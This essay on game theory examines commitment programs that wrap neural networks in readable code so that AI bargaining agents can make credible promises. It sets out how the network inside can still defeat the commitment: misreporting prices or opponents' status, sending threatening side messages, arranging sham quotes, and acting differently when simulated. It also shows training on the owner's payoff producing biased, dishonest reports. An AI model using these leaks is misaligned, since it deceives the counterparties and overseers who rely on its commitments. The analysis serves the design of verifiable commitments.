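# Commitment programs that call neural networks, and how the commitment leaks

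## Commitment programs and why a neural network needs one

In game theory, a player makes a commitment by giving up some of its later choices where the other players can see it, for example by signing a contract or burning the bridge behind its army. An agent can do this in software with a commitment program, a short program that it publishes and binds itself to run, and that the other party can read before they deal with each other. Game theorists have studied such programs since the 1980s, mostly as a puzzle about cooperation. They matter more now that firms let AI agents bargain and buy for them. These agents run on large neural networks, and nobody can reliably predict what such a network will do next by inspecting its internals, so an agent that consists only of a network has trouble making credible promises. One remedy is to put a small, readable program around the network and commit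 the agent to that program. How far this binds the agent depends on what the network can still do inside the program.

### Why it pays to tie one's own hands

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later chapter 2 of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked why anyone would want fewer options. He argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a buyer would like to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him, and the seller knows what it is worth to him. Saying "I won't go higher" doesn't help, since both of them know that he would. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price now costs him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who learns of the bet can take $16,000 or keep the house.

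The trick fails if the seller doesn't know about the bet or doesn't understand it, or if someone can undo it. Schelling points out, for example, that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. He also advises that threats should leave as little room as possible for judgment when the time comes to act, which applies equally here. A bargaining agent with visible instructions that it cannot change is therefore in a strong position.

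Commitment lets one side pressure the other, but it also makes cooperation possible. Schelling's example is a company's legal "right" to be sued. No company wants a lawsuit, but one that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract. People need binding promises whenever an agreement gives one of them a reason to cheat.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model of that situation. Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

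| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Textbooks label the four payoffs T = 5 (the temptation to defect on a cooperator), R = 3 (the reward for mutual cooperation), P = 1 (the punishment for mutual defection) and S = 0 (the sucker's payoff). Row does better by defecting whether Column cooperates (5 against 3) or defects (1 against 0). The same is true for Column, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by cooperating.

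A spoken promise changes none of these numbers. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) makes the point about agents that run on language models. Their owners can start and stop them at will, so they may lack the lasting reputation that holds people to their word, and others can treat their assurances only as cheap talk. Unconditional commitment doesn't help either. If Row irrevocably binds itself to cooperate, Column simply collects 5 and Row gets 0. What Row needs is a binding way to say "I will cooperate if you will". Ordinary life has devices of this kind, and *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* mentions two: legal contracts, where each side's duty depends on the other side's, and shop guarantees to match a competitor's price. (The price guarantees can keep prices at the monopoly level, so a device that helps the committed parties cooperate may be bad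 news for everybody else.)

### A game between programs

In a single simultaneous move, neither action can respond to the other. A program, though, can respond to another program's text. This is the idea of the program game. Each player submits a program in place of an action. A computer runs Row's program with the text of Column's program as its input, and Column's program with the text of Row's. Each program outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and the payoffs follow from the table as usual. If p₁ and p₂ are the two programs, then Row's payoff is

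U₁(p₁, p₂) = u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)),

where u₁ is Row's payoff in the original game and p₁(p₂) is the action that p₁ outputs after reading p₂. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by submitting some other program while the opponent's stays fixed. It is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, only with programs as the things the players choose.

The programs have to finish running, or there is no action to score. One can restrict the players to a language without loops, or count a program that never stops as having defected. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) allows the second option and also gives each program access to its own text.

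The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined program equilibrium in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), using the example of two programmers who each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. His solution is a one-line program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. This relies on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare.

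Suppose both players submit this line. Each program compares the two texts, finds them identical and cooperates, so each player gets 3. If Column switches to any other program, Row's program finds a difference and defects. If Column's new program cooperates with probability x, Column's expected payoff is 0 · x + 1 · (1 − x), which is at most 1, less than the 3 Column got before. The same holds for Row, so the pair is a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate, even though the game is played only once.

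This works for two reasons. Row's program reads Column's text before it acts, so it can penalise an offence in the same move. And if Column's program is the same as Row's and gets the same input, it will do the same thing, so checking that the texts match is as good as proving how Column's program will behave.

The program game allows cooperation without forcing it. If both players submit a program that always defects, neither can gain by switching, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that every pure equilibrium of the original game carries over in this way. Tennenholtz proved a "folk theorem" for program games: any payoffs that independent strategies yield in the original game are also the payoffs of some program equilibrium, provided each player gets at least as much as the others could hold it down to.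 In the table above that minimum is 1, so the payoffs can be quite unequal. In one equilibrium, Row always cooperates while Column cooperates two times in three, which gives Row 2 and Column about 3.67. The programs contain the agreed strategies and punish any player whose program text differs.

The copy check is also fragile. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if somebody from another community writes a slightly different version of the program, the two versions defect on each other, though both programmers wanted to cooperate. Researchers have built sturdier programs that look for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, or that simulate the opponent.

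### Readable weights, unreadable behaviour

The copy check only compares two files, so it doesn't require any understanding of what the programs do. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. A firm could publish all of them. If two firms ran exactly the same network, a simple program could compare the weights number by number, and Tennenholtz's construction would still work. But if the networks differed, the comparison would show only that they differ, and the firms would also need some understanding of how the networks behave.

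It is hard to work out a neural network's behaviour from its weights. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, note that the list of weights has no structure that a reader could use, and that many different lists produce the same behaviour. Having two networks read each other's weights is also difficult. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) points out that at least one of them would have to take in a model as large as itself, whereas most successful networks are orders of magnitude larger than their inputs. Proofs may not help either, because when the opponent is a large network, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its output, according to Cooper and colleagues.

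A theorem of Duclaux and colleagues shows how much this matters. They let each program receive partial information about its opponent, and say that a player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always make its program act differently without changing what the opponent observes. When both players have them, pure program equilibria can produce only the pure equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Column can replace a cooperative program with a defecting one that looks the same to Row and raise its payoff from 3 to 5, so mutual cooperation is not stable.

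The theorem does not strictly cover a player who holds the opponent's full weights, since that player can see any change to them. But the player can't tell which changes matter. It can defect on every change, which is the copy check again, or ignore changes it doesn't understand, which is almost the same as not seeing them. Testing the network doesn't solve this either. Duclaux and colleagues remark that observing only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs does not rule out a deviation on every other input.

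Evidence from negotiating agents suggests that networks don't reliably act as rational players should, so theory may not predict their behaviour well enough to make reading them unnecessary. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested two language models in the same auction, which was designed so that no bidder gains by misstating what the item is worth to it. One model's behaviour fitted the theory almost perfectly, and the other's barely fitted it at all.

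### The wrapper

Ordinary code is easier to check than a neural network. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, stress that people can inspect it, test it and in some cases formally verify it. One response is to have a language model write a readable program that plays the game instead of the network. The other is to keep the network and put it inside a wrapper, a small, readable program to which the agent commits. The wrapper calls the network, known as the learned component, and issues the agent's official action. The other player reads the wrapper and treats the learned component as a box that might return anything.

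In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, a survey of ways advanced AI systems might bind themselves, Anni Leskelä suggests separating the commitment from the agent's complicated reasoning and putting it in a mechanism simple enough for outsiders to understand. This is a software version of Schelling's bargaining agent with fixed instructions. Leskelä is not very optimistic about this approach, because simple mechanisms may be too crude to express most interesting contracts, and the intelligent agent would still be free to arrange its surroundings so that it can defect.

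A guarantee is a statement about the agent's behaviour that holds whatever the learned component returns. A leak is any way the learned component can defeat the purpose of the commitment while the wrapper runs exactly as written.

Here is an example with numbers. A firm wants to buy a batch of sensors, and its software agent negotiates with the seller's agent. The seller's list price is $120 per unit and the buyer opens at $80. The seller is reluctant to come down, because the buyer might pocket each concession and give nothing back. So the buyer commits to a rule: for every dollar the seller comes down from the list price, the buyer goes up by a dollar, but never above $100 and never above the lowest quote it holds from a rival supplier. Written as a wrapper, the rule looks roughly like this:

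```
ask = model.read_price(seller_message)
if ask is not a number from 0 to 120:
    repeat the last offer
else:
    price = min(80 + (120 - ask), 100, lowest_rival_quote)
    terms = model.suggest_terms(price)
    if terms are not on the approved list:
        terms = standard_terms
    send the official offer (price, terms)
```

If the seller asks for $110, the buyer offers $90. If the seller asks for $100, the buyer offers $100 and they have a deal. If a rival quote of $90 is on file, the buyer offers no more than $90.

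The wrapper calls a language model because a dozen lines of code can't interpret free-text messages. The model extracts the price from the seller's messages, suggests delivery dates, warranty and payment terms, and writes the reply that accompanies the official offer. Two lines of the wrapper are fallbacks for when it rejects a proposal or lacks a valid report. They repeat the last offer or use the standard terms. The code guarantees that the official offer never exceeds $100, whatever the model returns.

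The model can still affect the outcome in four ways. First, it supplies reports about the world or the other player, and the wrapper acts on them. If the seller asks for $105 and the model reports $120, the wrapper offers $80 instead of the $95 its rule called for. Second, it makes proposals for the wrapper to approve, and it could propose only those permitted terms that make the seller wait longest for payment. Third, it can take side actions, which affect the other player without passing through the wrapper, such as threatening bad reviews in the message that accompanies a permitted offer. Fourth, it can change the conditions the commitment depends on. For instance, it could persuade a friendly supplier to send a sham quote of $85, and the wrapper would then correctly refuse to go higher.

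None of these involves tampering with the wrapper, and the analysis assumes that the declared program is the one that runs. Tennenholtz's set-up guarantees this by having the players hand their programs to a shared computer. Two firms on the internet would need another guarantee, perhaps a host that both accept or a smart contract (a program that a blockchain executes), and Leskelä cautions that the reliability of even simple commitment devices could be illusory. Without the assumption, the buyer could publish one rule and run another, and its text would be cheap talk again. The assumption covers only the wrapper and doesn't limit what the model returns when the wrapper calls it, or what the model does between calls.

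## What the program guarantees when a learned call can return anything

The sensor buyer's wrapper guarantees that its official offers never exceed $100. It doesn't guarantee that the buyer will follow its announced rule of raising its offer by a dollar for every dollar the seller comes down, because that rule holds only if the model reads the seller's price correctly.

To put the difference exactly, write W[f] for the agent made of wrapper W and learned component f. An observer can read W but knows little about f, so let F be the set of all learned components that the observer cannot rule out. Then W guarantees a property φ to that observer if

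φ(W[f]) holds for every f in F.

An observer who knows nothing about the network has to put in F every function that the call could run, including functions that behave well for a thousand calls and then misbehave, functions that remember earlier calls, and functions that never answer. Because of the last kind, a wrapper that waits for its model without a time limit can't even guarantee that it will act.

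Publishing the weights in principle narrows F to a single network. But observers can't tell from the weights how the network will behave, so in practice F still contains one function for each way it might behave.

A high probability of cooperation is also not a guarantee. If Row thinks Column's network will cooperate 99 times in 100, Row may reasonably cooperate, since that yields 2.97 on average, against 1 from mutual defection. But the 99% is an estimate about Column's current network, which Column may be able to replace later.

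### Two wrappers

Both wrappers below play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the earlier payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0). `code` is the wrapper's text without the network's weights, and `APPROVED` is a published list of program texts.

```
def list_wrapper(opponent):
    if opponent.code == my.code or opponent.code in APPROVED:
        return C
    else:
        return model.choose(opponent)     # C or D

def judge_wrapper(opponent):
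    if model.approves(opponent):
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

A program guarantees a property φ only if φ holds for the worst possible f. `list_wrapper` guarantees that it cooperates with its own copies and with everything on the list, because in those cases it returns C before it reaches the model call. `judge_wrapper` always defects if f approves nobody and always cooperates if f approves everybody, so its code guarantees only that any answer will be C or D. It is the more readable of the two programs, but reading it gives an opponent almost nothing to rely on.

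`list_wrapper` guarantees that two copies cooperate with each other, but its last line makes the punishment of other programs depend on the network's output. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if neither player can gain by switching to another program. Suppose Column switches to a program that always defects, and Row's model answers C to that program with probability p. Column then expects 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p, which is more than the 3 from mutual cooperation when p exceeds one half. Replacing the last line with `return D` fixes this, but the program then ignores whatever the model could have worked out about unfamiliar opponents.

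Small changes in the logic also change who benefits from the guarantee. If the condition is "on the list *and* the model approves", the agent never cooperates with a stranger, whatever f returns. That protects its owner, but a listed opponent has no assurance of cooperation, because the model can reject it. If the condition is "on the list *or* the model approves", listed opponents can count on cooperation, but the owner risks the model approving a defector.

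### Comparing the text

Tennenholtz's copy check works on any program text, but when an agent contains a network, somebody has to decide how much of the agent counts as text. If only the wrapper code counts, a match guarantees only what the wrapper guarantees whatever the network returns. Suppose a seller's program keeps the code of `judge_wrapper` on file, because a buyer that ran it cooperated last month, and now cooperates with any agent whose wrapper code matches. A second buyer has the same wrapper code but a network that approves nobody. The codes match, so the seller's program cooperates and earns 0, while the second buyer defects and earns 5. If both buyers had run `list_wrapper` with the seller's program on the list, the match would have been enough, because that code alone fixes the action.

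Comparing the weights as well would catch the second buyer, but it would also reject the first buyer's own network after a routine update. Even agents with identical code and weights can act differently if their inputs differ. One copy of the network may receive a buyer's instructions and purchase records while the other receives a seller's. Language models also usually generate text partly at random. A complete check would have to cover the instructions, the data and the random numbers too.

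### Looking for a proof

A program can also act on what the opponent's text implies. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) introduced several programs that do this in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. The standard example is DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". Given a number k, DupocBot(k) searches for a formal proof, at most k symbols long, that the opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DupocBot, because it cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it.

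Two copies of DupocBot look stuck, as each needs a proof that the other will cooperate. They cooperate anyway if k is large enough. The argument uses a bounded version of Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic:

1. Let φ(k) be the statement "DupocBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)".
2. If φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, DupocBot(k) will find it and cooperate, which makes φ(k) true. The proof system can establish this implication by reasoning about DupocBot's code.
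3. The theorem says that when the system can prove such an implication for all large k, φ(k) itself has a proof of at most k symbols once k passes some threshold.
4. Both copies find that proof and cooperate.

Duclaux and colleagues re-derive this result in a fully specified proof system, and their argument shows that the threshold exists without computing it.

When DupocBot(k) plays `list_wrapper` and is on its approved list, the proof that the wrapper cooperates is easy. DupocBot(k)'s code is on the list, so the condition is true and the wrapper returns C. No step mentions the network. Against `judge_wrapper`, every proof has to depend on the model's answer. The statement "this wrapper cooperates with DupocBot(k) for every f" is false, so it has no proof of any length and DupocBot defects. The corresponding statement about the particular network inside the wrapper may be true. If so, someone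 could in principle prove it by writing out the network's calculation, but for a network with a billion weights that would take billions of multiplications, and k would have to be larger still.

The length limit matters even when the network plays no part in the decision. In the proof system of Duclaux and colleagues, a proof is never shorter than the sentence it proves. A sentence about one particular agent has to specify that agent exactly, including the weights of any trained network it contains, though these can be compressed somewhat. So with a modest k, DupocBot would defect even against `list_wrapper` if it looked for a sentence about the whole agent. To cooperate, it has to look for the sentence that starts "for every f", which leaves the weights out.

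All of this is theoretical, even for tiny programs. Duclaux and colleagues call the search computationally impractical. They proved what their programs do in about 159,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Language models wrote most of those lines.

DupocBot defects whenever its proof search fails, even against a network that would have cooperated. CupodBot ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection") has the opposite default, which is worse because it cooperates with any opponent whose defection it can't prove within k symbols. That includes nearly every large network, even those that will defect. Duclaux and colleagues settled how the two programs play each other, which Critch and colleagues had left open. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns DupocBot into CupodBot and turns every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two must take opposite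 actions. DupocBot can't be exploited, so it is the one that defects, whatever k is.

### Running the opponent

Cooper and colleagues prefer simulation, partly because it works on programs that nobody can interpret. They build on a program that Caspar Oesterheld published in 2019. With a small probability ε, it cooperates. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program and cooperates if and only if the opponent cooperates in that run. Two such programs don't simulate each other forever, because each run has a chance ε of cooperating without simulating further, and every run above it then copies that cooperation. With ε = 0.1, the chain is ten runs long on average, counting the outermost. An opponent that always defects gets 5 one time in ten and 1 otherwise, which averages 1.4, so it would do better to cooperate and get 3.

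Against `judge_wrapper`, such a program has to run the network, and it gets an answer where DupocBot got none. But the answer is useful only if the network behaves the same in the simulation as in the real game. In the design of Cooper and colleagues, the programs cannot distinguish the two. Each program computes its position in an imaginary repeated game from a sequence of random numbers, and passes a shortened sequence to the program it simulates. A simulated program cannot determine how many rounds come after its own, like a player in a repeated game who can't tell which round is the last.

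Simulation works for programs whose only inputs are random numbers and each other's code. A network in a commercial agent may also receive the current time, an inbox, live web pages and a bank balance, and whoever simulates it has to supply or invent all of these. If the network responds to differences between the simulated and real inputs, it can cooperate in every simulation and defect in the real game, earning 5 while the simulating program earns 0. This can happen without any scheming, since a network may behave differently when its inbox is empty.

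Simulation also requires the weights, or at least permission to run the network on chosen inputs. If the opponent hosts the network, the simulating program has to rely on the opponent's servers. With `list_wrapper` and a listed opponent, the simulation ends before it reaches the model, so none of these difficulties arise.

### Knowing something about the opponent

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* studies programs that have only partial information about each other. Each program sees a single number, which measures how much it differs from its opponent, and sets its probability of cooperating accordingly. Suppose both players submit "cooperate if the difference is below 0.1". If switching to a defecting program would push the difference above 0.1, a player who switched would lose the other's cooperation, so neither wants to switch. The programs don't have to match exactly or prove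 anything about each other. But the scheme fails if a network can defect on the one input that counts and stay nearly identical to its opponent on the other inputs used to compute the difference. Both players must also trust whoever computes the number.

Duclaux and colleagues generalise this with a model of partial transparency. Both players know a finite set Σ of programs that either might submit. When the opponent submits a program π, player i's program receives τᵢ(π), a probability distribution over Σ, which is its belief about what the opponent submitted. The two actions are then

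run(π₁ ‖ τ₁(π₂)) and run(π₂ ‖ τ₂(π₁)),

where run(π ‖ μ) is what program π does when it receives belief μ. If τ always puts all its probability on the opponent's actual program, this is the ordinary program game. If τ gives the same belief whatever the opponent submits, the players might as well be choosing actions directly. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma for every τ.

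In this setting, DupocBot looks at each program that its belief allows as a possible opponent and searches for a proof that the program would cooperate with it. It adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it finds a proof and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold α, the "caution parameter". This version can lose to a defector, because the actual opponent may be one of the programs for which it found no proof.

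Duclaux and colleagues tested eight short programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. Programs scored 2 each for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector scored 3 and its victim −1. The experiments blurred a program's identity in two ways, making programs look alike either if they acted alike against the same opponents or if their code had a similar structure. The transparency level t measured how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity the signal removed. They varied t from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and tried nine values of α for each t. They computed the equilibria for every combination, and also simulated populations in which programs that scored above average became more common.

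With full transparency, the eight programs had equilibria with full cooperation, full defection and a mixture of the two, but every simulated population ended in full cooperation. DupocBot was the only program that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium, always with a probability of at least 1/9.

With partial transparency, cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. At α = 0.8, all equilibria were mutual defection at t = 0.47, but at t = 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs needed more transparency. At α = 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for signals based on behaviour and 0.07 for those based on code, and at α = 1 only full transparency was enough.

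The sharp threshold may not hold, because two pairings among the eight programs depend on an unsolved problem about proof lengths. When Duclaux and colleagues assumed the opposite answer, cooperation still won at high transparency, but there was no longer a single threshold. The programs are also only a few lines long, and each player knows all eight candidates. Nobody has such a list for a large neural network, and Duclaux and colleagues leave the gap between their toy programs and large networks to future work.

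Their paper doesn't discuss wrappers, so this paragraph applies its model rather than reporting one of its results. Let each program be a pair (W, f). The opponent sees W but not f, so τ turns (W, f) into a belief that is certain about W and spreads its probability over F. This belief is the same whichever f the player picks. A player who submits `judge_wrapper` can therefore change its action by changing f, without changing the input to the opponent's program. These are the undetectable deviations of the last section. The theorem about them applies here because its proof only uses deviations from the program the player actually submits. In any pure equilibrium, a player with `judge_wrapper` makes its best reply to the opponent's action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means it defects, so the opponent does best to defect too.

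A player who submits `list_wrapper` against a listed opponent can change its action only by changing W, not f, and the opponent would see a change to W. If the last line returns D, two copies of `list_wrapper` form an equilibrium in which both cooperate, even though neither player knows anything about the other's network.

When the caution parameter α is 1, the adapted DupocBot cooperates with a wrapper only if it finds a proof of cooperation for every f to which its belief assigns positive probability. This matches the for-every-f definition, except that the proofs must also be short enough to find. Among the eight programs, α = 1 required full transparency, but a network's weights can stay completely hidden if the wrapper alone is enough to prove cooperation.

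A lower α means accepting some risk from networks that would defect. This may be sensible if both firms rent the same model from a third company and neither can alter it, though each could still change the instructions it gives the model. If the other side can train or replace its own network, the belief is an estimate of something the other side controls.

### The mechanism and its surroundings

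Suppose a parent buys a child a video game on condition that the child doesn't play it during exam week, and they lock the console in a safe with a timer. Inspecting the lock and timer can give the parent good grounds for believing that the safe will stay shut, but not that the child won't play at a friend's house. The parent has to trust both the mechanism and its surroundings, and can judge the surroundings only from what they know of the child and the friends. An app that sends an alert whenever somebody starts the game would reveal a broken promise after the fact, which is useful only if the parent can still do something about it.

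A commitment made in software can fail because the code has a bug or because the design depends on human behavior that changes. In 2016, attackers exploited a bug in The DAO, an investment fund whose rules were a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and took about $50 million. A proof that the code did what its designers intended might have caught the error. TerraUSD, a digital coin meant to stay worth one dollar, collapsed in 2022 although its code ran as designed. It collapsed because people stopped wanting a second coin that backed it.

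The property φ guaranteed for a wrapper has to be a statement about what the code returns. After the code returns C, somebody still has to deliver the goods or pay the bill. An agent can also return C and still harm the other player through side actions, which the proof doesn't cover.

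## Reports: when the program acts on what the network tells it

A wrapper often needs a fact that its own code can't establish. The sensor buyer's wrapper needs the seller's price, which sits somewhere in an email. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, `list_wrapper` recognises the programs on its list, but another firm may have tied its agent's hands with a contract in ordinary prose, and it takes a language model to read that. Suppose two firms both commit to this wrapper:

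```
def report_wrapper(opponent):
    if model.reports_bound(opponent.documents):
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

An agent is "bound" if it has committed to a wrapper of this kind. Both agents here are bound, so if both networks report correctly, both agents cooperate. The code alone guarantees no more than `judge_wrapper` did. But the network's output is now a factual report, so we can ask how often it is wrong and who gains when it is.

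### Honest error and biased error

Suppose each network mistakes a bound opponent for an unbound one in 10% of cases, and the two networks err independently. Both agents then cooperate with probability 0.81. With probability 0.09 only a player's own network errs, and that player gets 5. With probability 0.09 only the other network errs, and the player gets 0. With probability 0.01 both err and both players get 1. Each player expects

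0.81 × 3 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.89,

which is only 0.11 less than with perfect reports. For an error rate ε the sum comes to 3 − ε − ε².

A network can also make the opposite mistake and classify a defector as a bound agent. If this happens with probability f, a player who switches to always defecting has an expected payoff of 1 + 4f, which is less than 2.89 when f is below about 0.47. So even error-prone networks can support cooperation, provided their mistakes are unrelated to their owners' interests.

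Now suppose player 1's network is always right, and player 2's network falsely reports "not bound" with probability q. When it does, player 2 gets 5 and player 1 gets 0. Otherwise both get 3. Player 2 averages 3 + 2q, and player 1 averages 3(1 − q).

| q | Player 1 expects | Player 2 expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 3.67 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 4.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |

The payoffs at q = 1/3 are those of the unequal program equilibrium in the first section, where the programs spell out the unequal terms. Here both firms publish the same even-handed text, and the inequality comes from one firm's network.

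Player 1 still does better than under mutual defection as long as R(1 − q) + Sq ≥ P, which means

q ≤ (R − P)/(R − S) = (3 − 1)/(3 − 0) = 2/3.

So player 1 would tolerate a lot of bias if it knew q, but it doesn't. If player 2 defects in ten deals out of a hundred, player 1 can't tell from the count alone whether the network is clumsy or biased. An overall accuracy score wouldn't settle it either. Suppose a tester shows the network 100 bound agents and 900 unbound ones, and the network recognises every unbound agent but wrongly rejects half the bound ones. It scores 95%, although q is 0.5.

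### Training on the owner's payoff

Player 2's firm can end up with a dishonest network without intending to. Suppose it trains the network by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn more than average, and uses the firm's own payoff as the reward. The network starts out honest but imperfect, with q = 0.1. In 1,000 games against bound opponents, it correctly reports "bound" 900 times, earning 3 each time, and mistakenly reports "not bound" 100 times, earning 5 each time. The average is 3.2. The mistakes earn 1.8 more than average and the correct reports earn 0.2 less, so training makes the mistakes more common. The expected payoff, 3 + 2q, rises at the same rate for every value of q, so the firm's payoff still rewards a higher q at player 1's limit of 2/3.

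Training has the opposite effect on reports about actual defectors. Reporting a defector as bound earns the network's owner 0 instead of 1, so training removes that mistake. The network therefore learns to avoid errors that cost its owner money, while making more of the errors that cost the other player money.

If both firms train this way, their agents end up defecting in nearly every game, even though both have committed to cooperate with each other. Let q₁ and q₂ be the two networks' rates of false "not bound" reports. When player 1's network makes a false report instead of a true one, player 1 gains 2 if player 2 cooperates and 1 if player 2 defects. The expected gain is 2(1 − q₂) + q₂ = 2 − q₂, which is at least 1 whatever player 2's network does, so both rates rise towards 1. The firms are playing the Prisoner's Dilemma again, with reports as the moves. As with `judge_wrapper`, neither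 firm can detect the other's change.

A firm could instead train the network only for accuracy, on correctly labelled examples. That removes this source of bias, but the firm can bring the bias back by testing several versions and keeping the most profitable one. The other player does not see the training or the selection.

### A rule about reports can't make them true

Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies rules for people with private information. The designer fixes a function from reports to outcomes, and the participants choose what to report. A rule is incentive-compatible if nobody gains by lying. A wrapper is such a function, and committing to it does not fix the reports that go into it.

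No rewrite of `report_wrapper` can act on the network's report and also make honest reports the owner's best choice in every case. Suppose the wrapper cooperates with probability a after the report "bound" and with probability b after "not bound". If the opponent is bound and cooperates, the owner expects 5 − 2a from the first report and 5 − 2b from the second. If the opponent defects, the owner expects 1 − a or 1 − b. In both cases the owner prefers whichever report makes cooperation less likely, so the owner has no reason to misreport in either case only if a = b. The report then has no effect on whether the wrapper cooperates.

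Corrao and Dai (2023), in *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, study this problem in a more general setting. An informed sender wants a receiver to act in a certain way, whatever the facts are. The sender can commit to a rule that turns its report into a message for the receiver, but the rule can't check the report. They compare this rule with one that works on the true facts. Both require the same power to commit, so any difference between them comes from verification. They prove that whenever the verified rule beats plain talk, it also does strictly better than the unverified one.

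The unverified rule can still help a sender whose incentives conflict. In their example, a seller knows whether a product better suits two of its three potential buyers or the third. If buyers think there is a 20% chance that it better suits the third, the seller gets 2 sales by talking to them directly. An unverified rule raises the average to about 2.33, and a verified one raises it to 2.6. The unverified rule works by sometimes sending a message that leaves the seller with only one sale, which deters the seller from overstating how well the product suits the third buyer. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma has no such conflict, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does.

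### Charging for reports

If a sender has no incentive to report honestly, a contract could create one by charging for some reports. *Blockchain Mediated Persuasion* (Drakopoulos, Lo and Mulvany, 2023) studies a sender who learns the state of the world and wants to persuade a receiver to do something. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) summarises the model. The sender can't credibly commit to an arbitrary way of choosing messages, but can design a smart contract. The contract takes the sender's unverifiable report of the state, charges the sender an amount that depends on the report, and sends the receiver a message with credible randomness. In the abstract of a talk at NUS Business School (2024), Drakopoulos says that charging different amounts for different messages can make the sender report truthfully, which free mediation fails to do.

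Liu and Yu (2024) analyse contracts of this kind in *Money Burning Improves Mediated Communication*, using an example simple enough to work through by hand. A salesman earns a commission of 1 per sale. The product costs 5 and is worth 10 to the customer if it is good and 0 if it is bad. Only the salesman knows which. Suppose 30% of products are good, so 240 out of 800 are good and 560 are bad. A customer who knows only this won't buy, and she won't believe a salesman who calls everything good.

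The salesman can commit to a contract that acts on his reports. If he reports "good", the contract sends the customer the message "buy" seven times in eight and charges the salesman nothing. One time in eight it sends "certainly good" and charges the salesman 5. If he reports "bad", it sends "buy" three times in eight and "don't buy" otherwise, and charges nothing. If he reports honestly, the contract sends "buy" for 210 good products and 210 bad ones, so the customer breaks even on average and is willing to buy. The salesman expects 7/8 × 1 + 1/8 × (1 − 5) = 3/8 from reporting "good" and also 3/8 from reporting "bad", so he can't gain by lying. Without the charge he would earn 1 from every "good" report, so he would always report "good", and the customer would stop believing the messages.

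The salesman averages 0.375 per product, compared with 0 without charges and 0.6 with a contract that could inspect the quality itself. Larger and rarer charges raise his average slightly, but Liu and Yu's formula caps it at 3/7, or about 0.43. They find that, in general, charges reduce the loss from unverifiable reports but don't eliminate it. The contract has to enforce the charge, because in their setting a salesman who chooses to burn money to look sincere does no better than with plain talk.

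The salesman is indifferent between his two reports, so he has no reason to lie or to tell the truth. That may be good enough for an economic model, where one can assume that an indifferent person does what the designer wants. It is less reliable for a trained network, because training can't use the payoff to correct honest mistakes if both reports get the same one.

Charges can backfire in `report_wrapper`. Suppose its code charges the owner t for each "not bound" report. Before the charge, falsely reporting a bound opponent as "not bound" gains 2, and correctly reporting a defector gains 1. If t is less than 1, the network does best to report "not bound" every time. If t is more than 2, it does best to report "bound" every time, and defectors exploit the owner. If t is 1.5, it does best to lie about both kinds of opponent. It reports bound opponents as "not bound" for a net gain of 0.5,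 and it reports defectors as "bound" because the charge exceeds the gain from punishing them. A flat charge produces honest reports only if T − R ≤ t ≤ P − S, which is impossible with these payoffs because T − R is 2 and P − S is 1.

A charge that depends on what the opponent then does avoids this problem. Suppose player 2 deposits 3 with a third party, who gives the money to player 1 if player 2 defects while player 1 cooperates. A false "not bound" report then earns player 2 only 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 it earns from an honest report. Player 1 gets 3 either way. Player 2's expected payoff is 3 − q, so training on that payoff pushes q down. Player 2 loses nothing by correctly reporting a defector, because a defector can't claim the deposit. But the third party has to see both actions, and firms that can arrange such deposits have already solved much of the problem the wrapper was meant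 to solve. The network's report then matters mainly as protection against opponents who have deposited nothing.

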